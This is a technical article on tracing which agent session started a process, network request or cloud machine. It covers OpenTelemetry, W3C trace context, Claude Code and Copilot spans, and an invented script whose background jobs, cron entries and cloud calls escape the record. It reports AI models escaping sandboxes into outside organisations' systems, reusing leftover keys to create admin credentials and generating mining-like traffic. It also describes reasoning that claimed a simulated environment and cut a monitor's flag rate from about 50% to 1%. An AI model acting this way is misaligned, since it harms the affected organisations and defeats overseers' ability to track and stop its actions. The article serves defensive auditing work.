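# Tracing the origin of work when AI agents write and run their own code

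## What a lineage record is and where an agent's own record ends

For AI agents, lineage is the record of which task, session and tool call caused a given process, network request or cloud resource to exist. It is needed when someone finds a process or rented cloud machine still running and has to work out which agent task started it and what else that task started. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that sends the model its prompts and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is one action, such as running a shell command. A session is one continuous run of the agent on a task, with its own identifier.

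A lineage record can be complete enough to trace one machine back to its task, which takes only an unbroken chain of links between the two, but too incomplete to stop everything the task started. Stopping everything requires the full set of links, because one missing link is enough to leave something running.

Suppose an agent has to repair a failing test suite. It writes a script, `check.py`, and runs it through its shell tool. The script starts four worker processes, downloads a dataset, leaves a small web server running and orders a larger machine from a cloud provider. Then it prints "12 tests passed" and exits.

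### Processes and what they hand down

A process is a running instance of a program, and the operating system gives each one a number, its process ID. On Linux, a process usually starts another program in two steps. First it calls fork, which duplicates the calling process, according to the Linux man-pages entry *fork(2)*. The duplicate, called the child, has its own process ID and a record of its parent's ID. The child then calls exec, which replaces the copied program with a new one but keeps the same process ID. In the example, the harness starts a shell this way, the shell starts Python, and Python starts the four workers. These processes form a process tree.

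The kernel, the core of the operating system, holds the link between a parent process and its child at the moment the child starts. But a parent ID is only a number and does not identify a task or a tool call. A machine at a cloud provider has no parent process on the local computer.

Each process also has environment variables, which are named text values such as `PATH`, the list of directories to search for programs. A child starts with a copy of its parent's variables and normally keeps them after exec, so they are a natural place for an identifier that a process should pass to all its descendants.

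### Traces, spans and the traceparent value

Engineers who run large web services had to trace the origin of problems long before AI agents did. When a page loads slowly, any of dozens of servers could be the cause, and engineers use distributed tracing to find it. A span is one timed operation, and a trace is the tree of operations belonging to one request. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies common formats and libraries for this kind of data. Its documentation includes a sample span with a name, a trace ID, its own span ID, and start and end times about 56 microseconds apart. The span's parent field is empty, which marks it as the root of its tree. Every other span carries its parent's ID, so a tracing backend (the database that collects spans) can rebuild the tree even when the spans arrive from different machines.

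For this to work, each operation has to receive the trace ID and the ID of the span above it. These identifiers make up the trace context. The usual format is the `traceparent` value, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), and W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) gives this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Value here | Length | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
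| Version | `00` | 2 hex digits | Version of the format; `ff` is invalid |
| Trace ID | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | 32 hex digits | Identifies the whole trace; all zeros is invalid |
| Parent span ID | `b7ad6b7169203331` | 16 hex digits | The caller's span for this request; all zeros is invalid |
| Flags | `01` | 2 hex digits | Eight on/off bits, of which version `00` uses one, "sampled" |

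The value `01` sets the sampled bit, which means the caller may have recorded its side of the operation, while `00` means the caller did not. A set bit doesn't guarantee that a record was kept, because W3C treats the flags as recommendations and lets each tracing product decide what to keep.

None of the 55 characters identifies a user, a task or a session. The IDs are meaningful only when matched to stored spans that contain them. The trace ID above, if found in a server's log, can be linked to an agent only if the harness recorded its own spans under that ID and someone kept them.

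OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* uses an online shop to show how the context crosses a network. A service called Frontend handles a customer's checkout and needs product details from a second service, Product Catalog. With W3C's values filled in, one HTTP call goes as follows:

1. Frontend opens a span for the outgoing call, with the span ID `b7ad6b7169203331`.
2. Frontend injects the context: it writes the `traceparent` value into a header of the request.
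3. Product Catalog extracts the context from the header. It opens its own span with the same trace ID, a new span ID (`00f067aa0ba902b7`) and Frontend's span as parent.
4. Each service sends its finished span to the backend, which joins the two.

If Product Catalog then calls a third service, the new header keeps the trace ID and has `00f067aa0ba902b7` in the parent field. In the shop example, requests for product details take 300 milliseconds on average. Tracing them to their origin shows that the 330 requests a second from the shopping cart average 130 milliseconds, while the 40 from checkout average 1,703.

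The format gives a receiver no way to check that a `traceparent` value is true, so using the value as evidence of lineage means trusting the program that sent it. OpenTelemetry warns that outsiders can send forged headers, and suggests ignoring or cleaning context from untrusted sources.

### Why tracing worked for ordinary services

Injecting and extracting the context both require instrumentation, which is code that creates spans and passes the context on. Someone has to write this code into the program or load it. The best account of how a large company did this comes from Google, where a single web search could need thousands of machines. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that had by then been in production for over two years.

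The Dapper paper considers two ways to trace a request. One infers statistically which messages belong together, which leaves programs unchanged but takes more data to become accurate. Dapper uses the other, which tags every record with an identifier linking it to the original request and requires instrumenting the programs.

Adding tracing took little work because Google's applications shared the same libraries for threads, deferred work and remote procedure calls (RPCs, function calls that run on another machine). The Dapper team could therefore instrument the libraries and leave the applications alone. Each thread kept the trace context in its own storage, and deferred work carried the context of the code that had created it. The RPC library sent the trace and span IDs along with each traced call. The instrumentation took fewer than 1,000 lines of C++ and fewer than 800 of Java, and most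 application programmers didn't have to do anything. Sigelman and colleagues thought this was essential because, they wrote, tracing that relies on the active help of application developers "becomes extremely fragile" due to bugs and omissions.

Even at Google, 40 C++ applications and 33 Java applications, out of thousands, needed some manual work to pass the context on. Dapper could not trace a very small number of programs that communicated through uninstrumented libraries, such as raw network sockets. The team estimated that nearly every production process supported tracing, but had trouble giving an exact share because a process that produces no trace data is invisible to Dapper. For the same reason, checking how complete an agent's trace is requires a second count, independent of the trace.

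Dapper's first production version also kept only about one trace in 1,024, on the reasoning that a pattern worth noticing in a busy service will recur thousands of times. Sampling this way works for finding slow servers but not for tracing lineage, because the cloud machine in question may have come from a single request.

Dapper needed little work from application developers because Google built tracing into the libraries their programs shared. An agent writes `check.py` on the spot, in whatever language and with whatever libraries suit the task, so no platform team has had a chance to build tracing into it.

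### What current harnesses record

The harness itself is ordinary software, and its makers can instrument it once for all users. Anthropic has done so for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents a tree with one `interaction` span at the root for each user prompt, and spans for model requests and tool calls below it. For the test-suite task the tree might look like this, with invented timings, shortened span names and some child spans left out:

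```
interaction                 73 s
├── llm_request              6 s   model chooses its tool calls
├── tool (Bash)             44 s   runs check.py
│   ├── blocked_on_user      3 s   wait for permission
│   └── execution           41 s   success
├── tool (Agent)            18 s   starts a subagent
│   ├── llm_request          5 s
│   └── tool (Bash)         12 s
└── llm_request              5 s   model writes its answer
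```

An agent can hand part of its job to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent's spans nest under the tool call that started it, so delegation inside the harness stays visible. A tool span also includes an ID that matches the model's request for that call, and subagent spans include the subagent's ID.

Each prompt opens its own root span, so a long session may spread over several traces. The session ID, which every span carries by default, links these traces, according to Anthropic's guide to the Agent SDK, a library for building other agents on Claude Code. The same guide explains that the identity fields Claude Code attaches identify the application's credential, so an application with many end users has to add each user's identity itself.

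GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, produces much the same tree. According to GitHub's *Command-line commands*, the root is an `invoke_agent` span, with a `chat` span for each model request and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* gives an example of a run of about 15 seconds that includes a 50-millisecond file read and a 2-second shell command. Subagents appear under the parent's tool span here too.

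Copilot's SDK, which developers use to build the agent into their own applications, can extend the agent's trace into tools they wrote themselves. When the agent calls one of these tools, GitHub passes the `traceparent` value to the tool's code, and spans created there join the trace. This happens automatically in Python and .NET, but in Node.js the developer has to restore the context by hand. Either way, it works only for tools whose developers knew about tracing in advance.

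Many harnesses also reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for requests between an agent's harness and the servers that offer tools. The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 reserves the keys `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in message metadata; `tracestate` holds vendor-specific tracing data, and `baggage` holds free key-value pairs. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the W3C formats for these keys "when present", but does not list them among the fields that every request must have. The proposal behind the rule, which Model Context Protocol preserves as a historical record, aimed only to document what several implementations already did, so that nobody would rename the keys and break existing traces.

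The optional status matters because the same revision makes the protocol stateless. A client may mix unrelated requests on one connection, and a server must not infer from a shared connection that two requests belong to the same session. Without trace context or another explicit identifier, the server has no sound basis for assigning a request to a session.

Most of these features do nothing until an operator switches them on:

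| Feature | State by default | What enables it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: span tree | Off, in beta | Two telemetry variables and a choice of exporter |
| Claude Code: text of shell commands | Left out | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` |
| Claude Code: tool input and output | Left out | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT`; cut at 60 KB per field by default |
| Copilot command line: span tree | Off | A switch, a collector address or an output file |
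| Copilot command line: tool arguments and results | Left out | A separate content-capture setting |
| Copilot SDK: telemetry export | Off | A `TelemetryConfig` when creating the client |
| MCP: trace keys | Optional | The sender adds them |

GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring* notes that prompts and tool arguments may contain code and other sensitive material, which is a reason to leave them out of the record. But leaving them out makes later investigation harder, because turning on content capture after an incident does not recover the commands that ran before it.

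Spans can also go missing when everything is enabled, so a missing span is weak evidence that nothing happened. Claude Code sends spans in batches, every five seconds by default, and the unsent batch is lost if the process is killed. If the collector is unreachable, the agent keeps working and, by default, the application receives no error.

### The edge of the tool span

Suppose the operator had enabled every Claude Code setting in the table before the agent ran `check.py`. The tool span and its children would then contain the command, how long it took (41 seconds), that it succeeded, and its output. Anthropic's documentation for these spans lists no fields for child processes, network connections or cloud resources. The output contains only what the script printed, which was "12 tests passed". A script that only ran the tests for 41 seconds could therefore have left the same record.

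With the default content settings, the span holds less detail about the command. It gives the name of the command's first program if that program is on a fixed list that includes `git` and `npm`, and the word `other` if not. While tracing is on, Claude Code puts the trace context in an environment variable for each shell command, but a program adds to the tree only if it reads that variable and emits its own spans. `check.py` does neither, so its four workers, its download, the web server and the cloud machine are missing from the trace.

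## Finding the points where the record breaks

The trace of `check.py` stopped at the tool span because the script emitted no spans of its own. To restore the rest, an operator has to know which link is missing at each step, because child processes and cloud machines are missing from the trace for different reasons and need different fixes. Session S17 is an invented example with exact numbers, so that readers can count the losses.

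### Session S17

A user asks an agent to measure how fast a data-processing program runs. The agent writes `bench.py` and three small helper scripts, then runs `bench.py` with a single call to its shell tool:

```python
import subprocess, httpx
from pathlib import Path

for n in range(6):                           # 6 subprocesses
    subprocess.run(["./bench", str(n)])

web = httpx.Client()                         # a new HTTP client
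for n in range(40):                          # 40 web requests
    web.get(f"https://data.example/part/{n}")

log = open("upload.log", "w")                # background script
subprocess.Popen(["python3", "upload.py"], stdout=log, stderr=log)

Path("/etc/cron.d/bench").write_text(        # scheduled job, 03:00
    "0 3 * * * root python3 /work/rerun.py && python3 /work/plot.py\n")

key = Path("/work/cloud.key").read_text().strip()
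for n in range(3):                           # 3 API calls, 3 machines
    web.post("https://cloud.example/machines", headers={"Authorization": key})
print("benchmark complete")
```

All of this is ordinary Python. `httpx` is a library for web requests. `upload.py` waits for the results and sends 20 requests after `bench.py` has exited. Cron, the standard Linux scheduler, runs the commands in the `/etc/cron.d` files at the times given there. The cloud key comes from a file that someone left in the working directory.

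| Step | Processes | Requests | Machines | Section with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `bench.py` itself | 1 | | | "Recording every process inside the sandbox" |
| Subprocesses | 6 | | | "Passing the trace to child processes through environment variables" |
| New HTTP client | | 40 | | "Adding the session's identity to outgoing traffic" |
| Background script | 1 | 20 | | "Following work that continues outside the process tree" |
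| Scheduled job | 2 | | | "Following work that continues outside the process tree" |
| Cloud calls | | 3 | 3 | "Replacing raw cloud credentials with credentials tied to a session" and "Labelling the machines and jobs a session starts" |
| Total | 10 | 63 | 3 | |

That makes 76 items, counting each program once and leaving out the shells that start programs. The total includes only the first night of the scheduled job, which would otherwise add two processes a day until someone deleted the file.

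The tool call lasts 90 seconds and returns "benchmark complete". The harness shows it as one span, following OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI applications. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes these conventions.

### Where each link is lost

When `bench.py` starts the first `./bench` process, the kernel records the process ID of `bench.py` as the parent. The harness has a span ID for the tool call, but nothing connects the two IDs, because the span contains no process ID and the kernel doesn't track spans. If the harness puts the trace context into the environment, as Claude Code does, all six subprocesses inherit it, but none of them reports it. The kernel also discards its entry for each process, including the parent link, once the process has exited and its parent has collected the result, so a process list taken after the call shows none of the six.

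*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that observes agents from the kernel. The paper points out that a single shell command is enough to escape tracing at the application level.

The 40 web requests lose their link to the process that sent them when the script creates its client. `httpx.Client()` returns a client without instrumentation, so it sends the requests without a `traceparent` header. Any tracing in the harness applies only to the harness's own client, which runs in another process. Even if `bench.py` sent a trace context, the server at `data.example` would have no reason to extract it. The server's log lists 40 requests with a time, a path and the network address they came from. The address can replace the lost link only if no other session shares it.

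Neither ancestry nor timing links `upload.py` to the agent. `Popen` starts the script without waiting for it to finish, so `bench.py` exits, its shell exits and the harness closes the span while `upload.py` is still running. The kernel then assigns the orphaned script a new parent, either process 1 or a nearer ancestor that has registered to adopt orphans (a subreaper). The script's parent ID now leads to a system program instead of the agent. The 20 requests also come after the span's end time, so an investigator who searches the network log for the 90 seconds of the tool call misses all of them.

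Even recorders in the kernel can record the wrong parent for an adopted process. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel recorder that links a process to its parent when the process ends. The paper lists as a limitation that the parent at that moment may be a subreaper such as systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines, rather than the process that started it.

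In S17, `bench.py` schedules the 03:00 job by writing a line of text into a file, but no process in the session starts the job. Cron was running before the session began, and if the sandbox still exists at 03:00, cron reads the file and starts `rerun.py` and `plot.py` as its own descendants. They inherit cron's environment, so an identifier in `bench.py`'s environment does not reach them. The record therefore lacks a link from the file to the process that wrote it.

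Cui and colleagues tested a break of this type. An agent starts a script, the script writes a temporary file, and a separate command renames the file. A monitoring script that was already running on the machine, and that the agent did not start, then reads the renamed file and writes to its own log. The researchers recorded the same run with Langfuse, a tracing product for AI applications, and with their kernel recorder. The Langfuse trace contained the agent's instrumented steps but did not link them through the file to the monitoring script. The kernel record contained the whole chain. In one recording, a background service tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended. Cui and colleagues note that Langfuse can follow components that pass along a shared context. Plain text files and cron entries do not pass one along.

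For each of the three cloud calls, the provider's log records the time, the type of call, the new machine's identifier and the owner of the key, say an account called `build-team`. This is enough to trace a machine to the API call that created it, and that call to a key. But the key can't be traced to a session, because `build-team` may be serving two developers and 50 agent sessions with the same key. The machines also run at the provider, so all three keep running and costing money after the sandbox is destroyed. One session can also use keys left by another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model in a separate test run found signing-key material left by earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential.

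### Why the script has no tracing of its own

A model that can write `bench.py` can also write the few lines of code that tracing requires. When it leaves them out, the reason has more to do with where and why the script runs.

A program must set up tracing before it can emit a span. In the Python listing in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the program imports the tracing interface, a provider that creates spans, a processor that collects them in batches and an exporter that sends them. It then wraps each operation to be recorded in its own block. *Traccia* (2026), which presents a tracing platform for AI systems, reduces the setup to one `init()` call that configures the exporter and sets the sampling rate, but the program must still make that call inside its own process.

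A sandbox often lacks what these lines depend on. Someone has to install the library in the sandbox image, supply the address of a collector and allow traffic to it. Operators who lock down a sandbox's network may well block the collector too. If the library is installed but nobody has configured an exporter, the spans are not sent anywhere.

The script's short life is also a reason it may not be instrumented. Engineers instrument a service because they expect to repair it for years, but `bench.py` runs for 90 seconds and nobody opens it again.

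Many companies also start each new service from a template that already contains tracing. An agent's script starts from an empty file.

No published study appears to have counted how often agents add tracing anyway, either in throwaway scripts or in code generally. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers had coding agents using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash build complete multi-service systems from 200 specifications, then injected faults such as a killed database or a slow network. They examined the systems' logs because traces and metrics were "often incomplete or entirely absent", but they do not say in how many systems.

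The logs were also poor, with an explicit sign of the fault in only 4.95% to 13.99% of 1,615 injected cases, depending on the model. Systems that failed to run lower those figures, but the best result among those that ran was still only 20.62%. These systems were meant for deployment, so scripts meant for a single use probably log less, though nobody has tested that.

In a second experiment, Tao and colleagues removed the logging and tracing statements from 1,223 pieces of human-written code and asked the agents to put them back. Without a hint to add them, and with 1 as a perfect match, GPT-5.5 scored 0.551 for placing statements where the originals had been and 0.357 for recording the same content. Content matters more for lineage, because a log line in the right place doesn't help if it omits the session's identifier.

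*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 941 of 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents, or 20.7%, changed a logging statement. The study counted calls to logging functions in code that agents submitted to established open-source projects, so it provides little evidence about tracing and none about scripts that an agent runs once and leaves uncommitted.

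The study is more useful for judging whether telling agents to log works. Agents complied in 3 of the 36 pull requests where project instruction files called for added logging, though Ouatiti and colleagues caution that some agents may never have received the file. Logging changed in 14.8% of pull requests with any logging instruction and 20.8% of those without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The samples are small, but they don't support relying on an "always add tracing" instruction in the prompt.

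Models also used to struggle to add tracing. In Quesma's *Benchmarking OpenTelemetry*, models had to add it to existing programs, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 29% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 26%. InfoQ (2026) reported in February that the models had trouble passing the context along, among other things. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date. The scores also measured what a model does when someone asks for tracing, whereas the user in S17 asked for a benchmark.

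### Auditing a sandbox with a known script

An operator can find the breaks in a system by running a script whose effects are known in advance and counting how many of those effects appear in each record. The script should run the way an agent's code does, through a real tool call in the real harness and in the production sandbox image. Its cloud key should belong to a test account with a low spending limit.

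1. Write the script so that every item has its own marker: a number in each request's path, in each process's arguments and in each machine's name. Send the requests to a web server under the operator's control.
2. Write down the expected totals before the run. For `bench.py` these are 10 processes, 63 requests and 3 machines.
3. Start the recorders, open a new session, run the script through the shell tool and note the session's identifier.
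4. Leave the recorders on after the session closes, until the background script has finished and the scheduled job has run. Setting the job for ten minutes later saves waiting until 03:00.
5. Count the items in the harness trace, in the kernel's log of process starts, in the network log and in the cloud provider's log.
6. Compare the records marker by marker. Totals alone can mislead, because a duplicate entry can hide a missing one.
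7. For each item, note whether it is absent, present without a link to the session, or present with one.
8. Delete the machines and the cron entry, and check that both are gone.

In a sandbox that has all four records but no session labels, S17 should come out roughly like this:

| Record | Processes (10) | Requests (63) | Machines (3) | What ties the entries to S17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness trace | One span for the whole call | 0 | 0 | The session ID on the span |
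| Kernel log of process starts | 10 | 0 | 0 | Ancestry back to the harness for 8; nothing for the 2 cron jobs |
| Network log | 0 | 63 | 0 | The sandbox's address, if no other session shares it |
| Cloud log | 0 | 3 | 3 | Nothing; the entries give the key's owner |

All 76 items appear in some record, but most still lack a firm link to the session. Step 7 separates missing items from unlinked ones because a missing item needs a new recorder, while an unlinked one needs an identifier added to an existing record. "Joining the records and testing what they cover" turns such counts into scores.

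An HTTP client can send many requests over one connection, so a kernel log of network connections may have a single entry for the 40 requests to `data.example`. A proxy that forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it can also log only connections, not individual requests. The operator's own web server records the actual number of requests.

A test with one session also makes the system look better than it is. If S17 is the only session running, an investigator can assign every stray request to it by elimination. If the script runs in two sessions at once, with the same key and outgoing address, the investigator can tell the two sets of machines apart only by using recorded links.

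Cui and colleagues evaluated their recorder in much this way. They fixed the workload and drew the graph of processes and files that it should produce. They then ran the workload 30 times for each version of the recorder on each of two machines and inspected every resulting graph by hand. All the runs matched. The recorder therefore gives consistent results on the one chain they designed, but a different script could still expose a gap.

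The audit doesn't require the harness's source code. The benchmark suite in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measures closed products, including Claude Code and Codex, from outside. It places proxies in front of the model and the tools, adds hooks in the sandbox, and converts the data they collect to a common format.

### What working backwards has cost

Where the links are missing, an investigator has to infer them from whatever records survive. The developers of ROME, Alibaba's agent model, had to do this while training it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens what succeeds. Each attempt is called an episode. *Let It Flow* (2025), their report on the model, says the first sign of a problem came early one morning, when the cloud provider's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. These included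 attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

The team at first treated this as a conventional security incident, perhaps a misconfigured network rule or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and traces of the training episodes, and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The model's logs for those episodes contained the tool calls that had led to the traffic.

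So the records needed to solve the case existed, and their timestamps linked them. *Let It Flow* does not report the number of alerts or episodes, or how long the matching took. Matching by time is unreliable on a busy system because many tool calls are open at once. If a platform starts 600 tool calls an hour and each lasts 90 seconds, an average of 600 × 90 / 3,600 = 15 calls are open at any moment, so a single firewall alert has about 15 candidates. Repeated alerts reduce the number of candidates, as they seem to have done for ROME. For S17, the method could trace the 40 requests made during the tool call, but it would attribute the 20 later requests to the wrong calls.

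Anthropic had to search on a far larger scale in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had reached the internet from cybersecurity tests that should have been sealed off. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs, and that by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated to April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

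The review relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, the written records of what each model produced and what its tools returned. The search missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group. One of the runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times the original number, including other evaluations, training environments and subagent logs. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer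 could run a search this large, and the January case still took until August to surface.

A transcript records much the same information as a tool span with content recording turned on. Searching the transcript would find S17, because the agent typed the web addresses into its scripts, but could miss a script that took its addresses from a downloaded file and printed only "benchmark complete". Transcripts also contain the model's own account of events, which can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the transcript of an incident in which the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged around 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed.

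It is unclear whether network logs could have shortened the search. Anthropic wrote that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed "evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly", but did not specify which logs existed for which runs. In a letter to the company on 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected network logs of the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. He was repeating a question from August that, he wrote, Anthropic's reply had not addressed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, in a few cases live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact.

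OpenAI also had to reconstruct what its agents had done. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) draws on a talk that OpenAI gave in August. According to his timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to have some credentials revoked, and learned that its own agents were behind the attack when it found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

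## Passing the trace to child processes through environment variables

The easiest way to connect a process to a session is to put an identifier in an environment variable, which child processes inherit. Searching transcripts afterwards takes a lot more work. In S17, a variable that the harness sets for the shell reaches 8 of the 10 processes, but not the two cron jobs.

To appear in the harness trace, the eight processes still have to cooperate by reading the variable and emitting spans.

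### The OpenTelemetry specification

Several tools were passing trace context in variables called `TRACEPARENT` and `TRACESTATE` before there was a specification for doing so. The original proposal, OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification for Context and Baggage Propagation*, cites those tools as a reason to write a standard. The project moved the specification to beta on 16 April 2026 (OpenTelemetry, *Change Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers to Beta*, 2026), and it was stable by December.

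The stable text, OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, requires libraries to normalise HTTP header names such as `traceparent`, because environment variables conventionally have upper-case names without hyphens. The library changes ASCII letters to upper case, replaces any character other than a letter, digit or underscore with an underscore, and adds an underscore in front of a leading digit. `traceparent` becomes `TRACEPARENT`, and `x-b3-traceid`, from an older tracing format, becomes `X_B3_TRACEID`.

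The uppercase rule applies to reading variables as well as writing them, so on Linux a compliant child process ignores a value that a script sets as `traceparent` in lower case. The same script may work on Windows, which ignores case when it looks up a variable.

Parent and child each have a part to play:

1. The parent copies its own environment.
2. It injects the trace context into the copy.
3. It passes the copy to the call that starts the child.
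4. The child extracts the context as it starts up, so that its spans join the trace.

The specification forbids OpenTelemetry's libraries to start child processes as part of this, so step 3 always falls to the application's own code. With a provider and exporter already set up, the subprocess loop of `bench.py` would look like this:

```python
import os, subprocess
from opentelemetry import propagate, trace

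tracer = trace.get_tracer("bench")
inbound = {"traceparent": os.environ.get("TRACEPARENT", "")}

with tracer.start_as_current_span("bench.py", context=propagate.extract(inbound)):
    for n in range(6):
        with tracer.start_as_current_span(f"bench {n}"):
            outbound = {}
            propagate.inject(outbound)
            env = os.environ | {k.upper(): v for k, v in outbound.items()}
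            subprocess.run(["./bench", str(n)], env=env)
```

The trace gains seven spans, one for `bench.py` and one for each of its six subprocesses. The subprocess spans appear even if `./bench` contains no tracing code, because `bench.py` times each run itself. Each subprocess also gets its own copy of the environment with its own parent span, so any spans it emits stay separate from those of the other subprocesses.

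A script that does none of this still passes the harness's value to its children. Any spans they emit attach directly to the tool span, and the trace lacks only the step through `bench.py`. Inheritance preserves the link by default, whereas a web service that ignores the `traceparent` header normally sends its own requests without one.

A process's web requests carry the value only if something adds it to them. In GitLab's *W3C Trace Context (TRACEPARENT) Propagation to CI Jobs*, a plan for jobs that build and test software automatically, GitLab sets the variable, but the job's script still has to copy it into each request, for example with `curl -H "traceparent: $TRACEPARENT"`. Otherwise, the receiving service starts a new trace. All 63 requests in S17 would need this step, unless a proxy adds a header to outgoing requests.

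Agent platforms could borrow an idea from the same plan. GitLab proposes to calculate the trace ID from the number of the pipeline (the set of jobs that belong together) instead of using a random one. Pipeline 66 would get an ID of 30 zeros followed by `42`, which is 66 in hexadecimal. An investigator could then work back from the ID to the pipeline even if every span had been lost.

OpenTelemetry warns against putting sensitive information in environment variables. All code in a process can read them, and on many systems so can other processes or users with the right permissions. A random session ID is safe to pass this way, unlike a collector's password.

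### What Claude Code passes to a script

If the agent did write the version of `bench.py` with tracing code, four rules in Claude Code determine whether the script's spans reach the right place.

According to Anthropic's documentation, when tracing is active, Bash and PowerShell subprocesses inherit a `TRACEPARENT` variable containing the context of the active tool execution span. The spans from `bench.py` therefore appear under the tool call that ran it. The *Claude Code Changelog* lists the variable as added in version 2.1.98, so older versions do not set it, even with tracing on.

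Claude Code withholds every variable whose name begins with `OTEL_` from its subprocesses. claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.128* (2026) dates this change to 4 May and describes it as closing a leak. These variables contain the collector's address and sometimes its password, so without them `bench.py` can identify its parent span but has no address to send its own spans to. An OpenTelemetry exporter with no address defaults to the local machine, and a sandbox normally has no collector there.

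Anthropic's advice is to set the missing variables directly in the command. That suits a developer at a keyboard, but in an agent's session the model writes the command. An operator can instead use `CLAUDE_CODE_SHELL_PREFIX`, a setting that runs each Bash command through a program of the operator's choice. Anthropic suggests it for logging and auditing. A wrapper could be as short as this:

```bash
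#!/bin/bash
echo "$(date +%s) $$ $CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID $TRACEPARENT" >> /var/log/calls.log
export OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT=http://collector.example:4318
exec bash -c "$1"
```

The second line logs a process ID next to a span ID, a link that neither the harness trace nor the kernel records. `exec` keeps the process ID, so the logged ID belongs to the process at the top of the command's tree. The third line supplies the collector's address. A test run should confirm that both variables already have values when the wrapper starts.

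The wrapper runs as the agent's user, so the agent's code can also write to this log, and the operator should copy entries out of the sandbox promptly. Inside a container, the logged process ID follows the container's own numbering. On the host, the `NSpid` line in the process's `status` file under `/proc` lists both the host's ID and the container's ID for the process.

The third rule applies when `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` points to a custom proxy. Claude Code then stops sending `traceparent` headers, because some proxies reject unrecognised headers, and also stops setting `TRACEPARENT` for subprocesses. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1` turns both back on. Without this setting, `bench.py` finds no inbound context and starts a new trace, so its spans arrive but aren't linked to the session. Operators who keep the model's API key outside the sandbox by routing requests through a gateway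 are likely to run into this.

The fourth rule applies when another program starts Claude Code. Sessions started through the Agent SDK, or with the `-p` flag for non-interactive use, read `TRACEPARENT` from their environment and attach their spans to the caller's trace. Interactive sessions ignore it so they don't pick up a stray value from a container or build system.

A nightly job that runs `claude -p` can therefore appear in one trace with everything the agent's instrumented scripts did. If one of those scripts starts a second agent with `claude -p`, that agent can join the trace too, but it doesn't inherit the exporter settings and must get them from another source, such as the managed settings file that administrators use. Anthropic's `parent.source` attribute is `env` if the session joined an existing trace and `none` if it started its own. Searching for non-interactive sessions with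 `none` finds those that lost their link to an existing trace.

### Loading instrumentation at start-up

Most throwaway scripts contain no tracing code, but an operator can often load some into them without editing them. Many language runtimes read options from environment variables before they run a program. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, lists the ones its own product uses:

| Runtime | Variable | What the operator adds |
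|---|---|---|
| Python | `PYTHONPATH` | The directory that contains the tracing code |
| Node.js | `NODE_OPTIONS` | `--require` or `--import` and a tracing module |
| Java | `JAVA_TOOL_OPTIONS` | `-javaagent:` and the path of a tracing agent |

In Python the process works as follows:

1. When the operator builds the sandbox image, they install `opentelemetry-distro` and an exporter, then run `opentelemetry-bootstrap -a install` to add instrumentation for individual libraries.
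2. The command `opentelemetry-instrument` puts a directory at the front of `PYTHONPATH` and starts the program.
3. As Python starts, it looks along that path for a module named `sitecustomize` and imports it, as slides from a 2025 FOSDEM talk explain.
4. That module replaces functions in popular libraries with versions that also emit spans. OpenTelemetry's *Python zero-code instrumentation* calls this monkey patching.
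5. The script's first line runs, and its calls to those libraries now produce spans.

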